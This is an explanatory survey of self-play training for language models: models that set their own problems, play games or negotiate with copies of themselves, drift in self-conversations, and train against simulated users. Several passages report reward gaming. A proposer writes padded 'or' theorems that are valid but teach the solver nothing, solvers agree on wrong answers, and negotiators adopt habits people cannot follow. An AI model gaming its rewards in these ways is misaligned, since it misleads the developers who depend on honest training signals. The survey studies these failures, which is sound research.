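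SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, deliberately draws on outside material. Its proposer reads documents sampled from a collection of 15,000 and writes whole environments as Python programs, such as a game or a simulated set of office tools. Each program responds to the solver's actions over many turns and checks whether the solver succeeded. The proposer also writes a hint, and part of its reward is the amount by which the hint raises the solver's score. In one audio task, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. The larger part of the reward favours environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time. SPADE raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 50.2 to 58.3 over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Training on a fixed set of 400 hand-built environments raised it to 53.0. An earlier method, SPICE, used documents in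 a similar way to write single questions.

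## Why self-set problems stop helping

A model that writes its own problems need never run out, but the gains from practising on them usually stop early. R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct, improves a model for about three rounds and then makes it worse. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of R-Zero's training answers that were correct also fell, from 79% to 63%.

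Researchers call it a plateau when further training stops helping, and a collapse when training destroys ability the model had. Self-set problems can lead to either. The proposer may drift towards difficult but useless tasks, or the solver may settle on consistent but wrong answers. A reliable verifier protects against wrong answers, but not against useless tasks.

Zero-sum game theory offers little help here because a model that writes theorems and a model that proves them are supposed to cooperate, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out.

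### Hard theorems that taught nothing

Bailey and colleagues at Stanford studied useless tasks in Lean, a formal language whose compiler accepts or rejects each proof, so wrong answers could not earn a reward. They collected 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level, and measured how many a 7-billion-parameter model could prove if it kept training. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, already specialised in Lean.

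Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), shows the proposer a theorem that the solver has never proved and asks for a simpler one that might help. The solver then attempts all the theorems, original and new, eight times each. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how clean each new theorem is. The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of attempts that prove the new theorem, R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to 0 if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide's score combines three ratings:

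R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 reduces the whole score to 0.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the theorem's conclusion were a messy combination of unrelated clauses, the reward would be 0, even if its difficulty were suitable.

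Bailey and colleagues also trained a version without the Guide, in which only difficulty earned a reward. After about four million attempted proofs, its proposer began to write theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of them, so the proposer could probably make a theorem difficult by hiding one provable claim among several others. The proofs were valid, so Lean accepted them. The solver got far more theorems of suitable difficulty to practise on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems than the solver trained with the Guide.

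### Where the curve flattens

To estimate how far each version could get, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of original theorems that the model had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half of its eventual gain after C_mid attempts, and B determines how quickly it approaches the ceiling. If B is 1, the model needs 9 × C_mid attempts to make 90% of its gain and 99 × C_mid to make 99%, so the last few theorems take far more attempts than the first.

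The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the ceiling for reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. SGS passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, but it was also approaching a plateau, with about a third of the theorems unproved. Some of these may be unprovable, because the last check for faulty theorems relied on a language model's assessment.

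Without the Guide, the ceiling was 65.5%, only 1.6 points lower. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fits. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1%. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps.

Showing the proposer the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more than the Guide. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone, although the proposer wrote many difficult theorems. They also tried a proposer that saw the unproved theorems but was never trained. Self-play with this proposer beat reinforcement learning alone but not the version that lacked only the Guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote.

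After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version proves in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, because its total includes every theorem it proved at any point in roughly 200 rounds of eight attempts per theorem. A model with a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has only a 0.4% chance of proving it within four attempts, but about an 80% chance within 1,600.

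SGS also did better than repeated sampling without any training, so repetition does not explain the whole result. SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone had never proved, but it made eight million attempts, while reinforcement learning alone made only four million.

People also contributed more to the Guide than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. In the final version, the Guide is explicitly instructed to give poor ratings to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses. Such conclusions are rare under SGS, which shows that the penalty worked, but not that a model can recognise a useless theorem without being told what to look for. Bailey and colleagues also expect that a Guide that is never trained further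 will not be enough for the hardest problems.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the Guide's opinion with a measurement. It starts from a set of reference tasks that represent what the solver should learn. Let L_ref be the solver's error on these tasks, and let g_ref and g_task be the gradients, the directions of weight change that would most increase the error on the reference tasks and on a new task. After one small training step of size η on the new task,

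L_ref(θ − η g_task) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η (g_ref · g_task)

If the gradients for the reference tasks and the new task point in similar directions, their dot product g_ref · g_task is positive, and practising the new task should also reduce the error on the reference tasks. CompassPlay rewards the proposer for this alignment. In Lean, a model trained this way proved as many theorems as one trained for 150 rounds with a reward for difficulty, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. In coding, it scored a modest 1.5 points higher than a model trained with Absolute Zero's reward, and it needed a small set of outside tasks as its reference.

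### Running out of variety

A proposer also depends on the solver giving varied answers. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. If a solver gives two answers equally often, its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% of the time, its entropy falls to about 0.06.

When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common method that compares replies within a group, its entropy fell rapidly. A solver that writes almost the same proof every time tends to succeed in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and SGS ended up no better than CISPO without self-play. In the version that worked, the solver trained only on correct proofs of theorems it had proved in at most half of its attempts, and its entropy stayed stable.

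Proposers' questions also become less varied. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by the different pairs of neighbouring words they contained. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer and so contained more different pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder to answer, though it didn't require deeper reasoning.

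R-Zero penalizes repetition, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell while repetition rose. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. It also compares the questions' wording rather than their solution method. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and another how many motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. Both are solved with x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28.

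R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then compares the program with those from earlier rounds. Similarity has a maximum of 1. The penalty is

½ [highest similarity − 0.5]₊ + ½ [average similarity − 0.25]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0. A question whose program has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and 0.35 on average receives a penalty of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The solver also practises some old questions again, so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

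After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.7 on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with R-Diverse and 49.1 with R-Zero. Two more rounds raised R-Diverse's average to 52.6, whereas R-Zero usually stops improving or declines at that stage. Five rounds is still a small number, and each had only 15 solver training steps.

A simpler remedy is available when problems have properties that can be counted. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints. It limits how many stored problems can have the same type, number of variables, number of constraints and goal (maximise or minimise). Letters and other open-ended requests don't have a similar set of properties to count.

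### Consistent wrong answers

A Lean solver can't earn a reward for a false proof. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigated what happens when training lacks this protection. The study used Qwen3-4B-Base and Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output, and changed three parts of the loop independently.

- **The solver's reward.** Under "truth", an answer has to match Python's output. Under "agreement", each of 16 answers earns the share of the group that gives the same answer.
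- **The proposer's reward.** This is always 1 minus the solver's success rate, but Pu and colleagues measured success either against Python's output ("truth") or against the output that the proposer itself claimed ("own claim").
- **The data gate.** When the gate is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any readable proposal can enter.

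The table shows the accuracy of the seven combinations they tested, on the Python task and on a simpler "twin" of it.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
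| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, every model improved greatly with the gate and collapsed without it. Chen and colleagues say this research shows that models collapse by default if either the gate or the reward's connection to the truth fails. The results support this only for the gate. With the gate on, a model whose rewards never used the correct output still reached 0.67, though it had some outside help because the gate runs Python.

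Without the gate, the models collapsed in two ways. In one, the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers and learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. As with majority voting on a fixed set of questions, training can't correct a mistake once all 16 answers share it.

When the solver was rewarded for correct answers, the trouble came from programs with no single correct output. For example, a Python program that joins the words in a set into one string may order them differently each time it runs. Even a solver that fully understands the program can only guess the order. Such programs filled the training pool, and the reward no longer reflected whether the solver understood the programs.

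The twin task rules out this kind of ambiguity by replacing Python with a tiny language of 15 operations on two whole numbers. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), ADD(x, 1), MUL(y, 2)) means "if x is greater than y, add 1 to x, otherwise double y". With x = 3 and y = 1, the answer is always 4. The language does part of what the gate does, so solvers trained on the truth stayed near their starting level without a gate. Solvers trained on agreement still got worse, which suggests that their failure comes from the reward rather than from quirks of Python. Each score comes from only 150 questions, so it has a standard error of about 0.04, and even the gains with the gate on are fairly uncertain.

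Giving the proposer access to Python's output did not help a solver that trained on agreement. Without the gate, training collapsed faster with this access than when the proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that seeing the correct output leads the proposer to write cleaner, better-structured programs, which lets the solver reach a consensus more quickly. The correct output affects which programs the proposer writes but isn't part of the solver's reward, so it can't stop the solver from agreeing on a wrong answer.

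The collapse was clearly fast, but the explanation is less certain. Pu and colleagues also write that solvers agree most easily on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with that explanation. And on the twin task, the solver paired with a truth-checking proposer finished at 0.38, well above the other solver's 0.18.

### When the gate leaks

Any real filter will make mistakes. To test how many a model can tolerate, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims. The table shows accuracy on the Python task late in training.

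| Failed programs admitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

These percentages are shares of the programs that fail the check, not of the training pool. If half of all proposals fail, a 40% leak makes bad programs 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of what enters the pool.

A leak of only 5% did damage that the test scores didn't show. The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Even after the collapse at 40%, the model scored 0.329 on a broader set of tests that included easier and less closely related tasks, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. A developer would therefore get a much earlier warning by checking a sample of the training answers than by watching general benchmarks.

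Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.668 the model reached with a 5% leak from the start. Results may vary a lot from run to run, so the point at which a leak becomes dangerous is uncertain.

A strict gate prevented collapse, but the model still plateaued. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until step 440 by reusing stored tasks, and then stagnated. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. This gate also would not have stopped the proposer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment from writing theorems full of "or" clauses, because such theorems are valid. Pu and colleagues suggest combining their gate with a Guide.

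### Documents and human examples

Stricter filters can't supply tasks that the proposer is unable to write. SPICE, developed at Meta, addresses this by giving the proposer a document that the solver doesn't see, so the two roles have different information even though they share the same weights. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the document, so the answer depends less on what the model has already learned.

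The proposer earns most when the solver succeeds half the time. If Var is the variance of the solver's scores, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for a valid question is

exp( −(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

Four successes in eight attempts give a variance of 0.25 and a reward of 1. Two successes give a reward of 0.82, one gives 0.37, and none gives 0.04.

In one example, the proposer generated questions from a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, its question was about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later question was about the distance from an alien planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The solver had to set up a ratio to find the answer, about 149.6 million kilometres.

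Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 20,000 documents for 640 iterations. In the experiment that isolated the documents' effect, self-play without documents raised the model's average score from 35.8 to 40.7, and self-play with them raised it to 43.9. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. It averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning when trained with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when trained with only general documents.

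*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* (Yu et al.) proposes R-Few, a method that uses a small number of human examples instead. The proposer sees between zero and five of them before writing a question. Seeing several keeps its questions closer to the kinds people ask, while seeing none leaves it free to explore. The solver trains on a mixture of human-written and model-written questions, selected for medium difficulty. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

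| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner trained on the full collection that R-Few sampled from. R-Few matched it on the larger model with a twentieth of the examples, but scored 3.6 points lower on the smaller one. The comparison with SPICE is approximate, because Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from the SPICE paper. R-Few's solver also trains directly on the human answers, so some of its gain may come from ordinary training rather than better self-written questions.

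The best evidence about long training comes from SGS, with its millions of attempted proofs, followed by SPICE, with 640 iterations. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 700 steps, but at 128 solver answers per step, the longest produced only about 90,000 answers. R-Few kept the length and variety of its questions stable, but its solver trained for only 100 steps and its proposer for 50. R-Diverse's runs were similarly short.

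### Whether a fixed library is enough

SPICE's documents are a fixed collection, and Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that such a collection will eventually stop helping. In their view, a loop can keep improving a model only if each round gives it more to learn. To define this, they consider the shortest description of the training data X that a learner of limited size and computing power could give:

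min over P of { |P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ] }

|P| is the length of a model P of the data, and the second term measures what P still fails to predict. For the best P, |P| represents the structure that the learner can absorb, while the second term represents what looks random to it. A thousand copies of the same sum contain almost none of either. A thousand random numbers contain plenty of randomness but no structure. Useful tasks have a lot of structure that the learner is able to find.

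Under this definition, self-play can teach a model something even without outside information. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering the primes from their product can be extremely hard, so a model can set problems it can't yet solve. But if a problem is far too hard for the solver, its structure looks like noise and the solver learns nothing from it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system must meet three requirements. The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver. The model must get larger or spend more computation on each answer so that it can absorb more complex material. The proposer must look for new outside information that suits the solver's current ability, rather than draw on the same collection throughout.

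Their experiments support their explanation of the problem more than their proposed solution. Using the tasks from Absolute Zero, they estimated how much learnable structure the self-written data contained. The amount fluctuated sharply over successive rounds instead of rising, and the solver's performance declined. They did not build a system that met all three requirements. They acknowledge that their measure is new and not widely validated, and that structure a model can learn may not help with the tasks people care about.

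SPICE's results don't show whether a fixed collection of documents is enough. Its score was still improving steadily with the same 20,000 documents, but at 128 documents per iteration, a run of 640 iterations used each document only about four times. Liu and colleagues suggest having the proposer start from the solver's failures, search for documents about them, and write new tasks from what it finds. This would require a model to recognise what it doesn't know and write a search query for it, which they consider a major unsolved problem.

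## Models in conversation with copies of themselves

A model that proposes its own training tasks needs outside documents once it can no longer write new ones. Conversation is an easier source of new situations, because each reply changes what the model must respond to. Two copies of a model can argue, bargain or chat for as long as a developer will pay for the computation.

What models could learn from talking to copies of themselves depends on whether anything scores the outcome. In poker, training can reinforce the winner's play, but a chat between two assistants ends without a result that the developer could use to decide which replies to encourage.

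### Games with a winner

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation. The prompt specifies which player the model is, and on each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The game's rules determine the result. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 in a draw.

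Many games favour one side, and this can mislead training. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. Training normally subtracts an average reward, but in a zero-sum game the average over both players is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. SPIRAL instead keeps a separate running average, b, for each game G and role p:

b(G,p) ← α b(G,p) + (1 − α) R

A = R − b(G,p)

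R is the result for that player, α sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the advantage that training uses to update the weights. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without separate averages, training would tend to reinforce whatever the first player wrote, just because it had moved first.

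The separate averages were essential. Without them, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. None of the models trained on benchmark-related questions during this experiment. The models in the middle column imitated 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

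| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Skills from the games transferred, but the large gains were in the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so training probably made the model use its existing reasoning habits more often.

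Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its math solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its math solutions.

Training against a copy also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that opponent. In self-play, the model won only slightly more than half its games against a version from 16 steps earlier, so its opponent stayed well matched.

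A follow-up, *Stratagem* (2026), compared training on one game with training on several, and found that training on several gave the best results on six of nine benchmarks. It is less clear that the method extends to richer social situations. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SPIRAL and similar methods use only two players and no hidden teams. Earlier work had found that in games where players hide which side they are on, rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach models to identify each player's side.

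### Bargaining with a copy and with people

Most conversations are at least partly cooperative. In 2024, Liao and colleagues tested self-play on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, whose rules they could adjust from cooperation to outright conflict. Two players see a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them. They exchange messages, and then each submits a private list of the items they want. If the lists don't fit together, both players score zero. Otherwise, if the first player's items are worth X to that player and the second player's are worth Y to the second, the first player earns

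R₁ = X + λY

With λ = 0, players are rewarded only for their own items. With λ = 1 they share a common score, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. If X is 6 and Y is 7, the first player earns 6 when λ = 0, 13 when λ = 1 and −1 when λ = −1.

Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the conversations with above-average scores. Sixty crowd workers also played against checkpoints from different rounds. In the table, a deal is "efficient" if neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

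| Version | Partner | Score | Games with a deal | Games with an efficient deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | Copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Own score only | Person | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative | Copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

These gains contradicted the common view that self-play fails in cooperative settings without human examples of the task. But GPT-3.5 started from a very low level and mostly learned to follow the rules. In the version where players cared only about their own scores, the share of messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not improve over the rounds, so the model apparently did not become a better negotiator. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 in the two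 versions without this training, so a newer model would have less to gain.

The cooperative results also show that partners who train together can develop habits that people don't share. The trained model reached an efficient deal in 89.6% of games with a copy but only 38.0% of games with people. During training, the copies' conversations grew longer, and they often listed their exact private values. This works well with a copy, which processes every word. People sometimes didn't finish reading overly long messages and then submitted lists that didn't match. Training kept the long messages because they earned high scores in self-play, where no person had to read them.

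A developer who tests a model only against a copy of itself may not notice that it is getting worse at playing with people. In one experiment, a model first learned from games played by GPT-4, then trained by self-play in a version of the game where players cared only about their own scores. Its average score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds of training, then fell to 3.6 in the third. Its score with a copy stayed between 5.5 and 5.8 throughout.

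Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, even though its theoretical support is strongest for zero-sum games. The model learned to reach deals with its copy, but it did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach deals with people. Messages are useless in such a game between fully rational players, and a player who expects a negative score does better to refuse any deal and take zero. The theoretical guarantees apply to optimal play, and ten rounds of imitating above-average games may leave the model far from it.

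### Conversations without a score

For the May 2025 system card, a report published alongside Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them no task, only minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively. By the 30th turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, and they commonly included Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

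Anthropic called this drift a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained Claude to do this. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave Claude specific tasks or roles. When the copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

One explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that a model's slight biases accumulate when it responds to itself. If, for illustration, each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would roughly double in seven turns and grow about 17-fold in 30. A tendency too small to notice in one answer could therefore dominate a long conversation. A human user would probably interrupt this by asking for something else.

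The most common topic of these conversations has changed between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 most often discussed consciousness, in about 72% of conversations. Opus 4.6 most often discussed "performativity", in about 46%, and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself, in about half. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular discussion of their inability to conclude.

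Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other companies' models have similar tendencies. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one copy of a model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. A separate program turned each response into a list of 384 numbers that represented its content and style. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for the topic, so that the remaining differences reflected how a model talked more than what the debate was about. They then compared the final responses using a separation score:

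S(A) = min over B of d²(A,B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance between model A's final responses and their centre. d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between a final response from A and one from another model, B. The score uses whichever model is closest to A. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as evidence that a model has its own region. This threshold is too low because d² includes the scatter within both models' responses, so two models with identical sets of final responses would score 2.

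There is better evidence that each model's conversations end up in a separate region. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' debates started out similar and gradually moved apart. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. The models also had recognisable habits. A judge model rated how much each one commented on the conversation itself, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest at 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Haiku's conversations with itself were often about the conversation.

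However, copies with no assigned side settled on stable opinions, which differed between models and did not simply grow stronger with repetition. Small biases therefore do not always accumulate.

Pairing a model with a different one changes where it ends up. Let s_A and s_B be the models' final responses after talking to their own copies, and m be A's final response after talking to B. Ko and Geiping measured B's pull on A as

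α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

α measures how far A moved towards B's usual endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Part of this may be an artefact, because two runs of the same model differ by chance and the formula counts some of that difference as movement towards the partner. But the models' behaviour also changed, and those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself. A developer who uses a second model to add variety may therefore bring in that model's habits too.

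### What the drift could do to training data

Neither Anthropic nor Ko and Geiping trained a model on these conversations, so their effect on the weights is a matter of inference. The simplest method would be to train a model to imitate its own replies, each in the context where it originally wrote them. On average, this would teach it nothing. If π(y|x) is the probability of reply y in context x, the average weight change is proportional to

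Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible replies. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes that make some replies more likely cancel those that make others less likely. A score breaks this balance by giving some replies more weight than others, which is how SPIRAL and the negotiation experiment changed their models. Without one, only chance differences between the sampled replies and the true probabilities change the weights.

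The drift would matter more if a developer trained the model on the transcripts as ordinary text or on only the later turns. The model would then learn to produce at the start of a conversation what it used to produce after 20 or 30 turns. Its next conversations would start closer to the attractor and might move further towards it. A user who wanted help with a letter to her brother might then get more reflection on forgiveness and less help with the letter. Shorter conversations and varied openings would probably reduce the problem, but this too is untested.

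### Simulated users

One copy of a model can play a user with a specific goal while another acts as the assistant. The goal keeps the conversation on task, and a judge can score whether the assistant met it. The assistant can also practise without exposing real people to an unfinished model, but the simulated user may not behave like a person.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. Each simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, that the assistant had to work out from the user's messages. After up to five exchanges, two judge models that knew the goal scored the whole conversation.

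Some of the simulators were ordinary assistants told to act like a user. Another had trained on real users' messages in the WildChat collection. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. WildBench is a set of real requests, scored by other model judges. The last column reports the choices of people who held writing conversations with both assistants and picked the better reply at each turn. The study had 283 participants.

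| Simulated user during training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to act as a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Same, but opening with a real user's message | 59.9% | – |
| Model told to act as a user with a given persona | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The simplest simulator made training look far more successful than it was. Training raised the assistant's average score from the judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, yet people preferred the trained version to the untrained one only about half the time. The assistant had apparently learned to deal with an unusually clear and cooperative partner. A simulated version of the woman might explain in her first message that she wants a short letter that blames nobody, while the real woman might discover this only after reading two drafts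 she dislikes.

Using a larger model to simulate the user improved the assistant when that model had trained on real messages, but otherwise made no significant difference. Increasing the trained simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding what a user wants.

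Other comparisons with real people found similar errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did, behaved more alike and objected less when things went wrong. Simulators that also rated the assistant often rated it higher than people did, so they could reward work that a real user would reject. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing. These simulators missed some common human behaviours and showed others that people did not, though combining two simulators with different strengths helped somewhat.

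Developers can correct some of these errors. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a method that rewrites precise requests as vague ones, so that the assistant learns to ask for clarification only when necessary. But even a simulator trained on real messages can become outdated. Suh and colleagues used one trained on conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. As training changes the assistant, it will give answers that those people never saw, and the simulator will have to extrapolate how they would have reacted.

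### How rare cases disappear

A developer might update a simulator using conversations with the latest assistant, then train the next assistant with the updated simulator. If no new human text enters this cycle, each model learns increasingly from text that other models wrote. This can lead to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. As *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises it, a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs gradually forgets the original data and ends up producing uniform, often meaningless text. Model collapse doesn't require a faulty reward, unlike the collapse of training on problems a model sets itself.

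Chance alone can start the process. If people write 100 letters of apology and only one uses humour, a model that learns from them perfectly will use humour 1% of the time. This model then writes 100 letters, and the next model learns only from those. The probability that none of them uses humour is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, humour disappears permanently, because no later model will be trained on an example of it. If two letters use humour instead, the next model will use it 2% of the time, but it could still disappear later.

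| Generations of models | Chance that humour has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | about 73% |
| 10 | about 84% |

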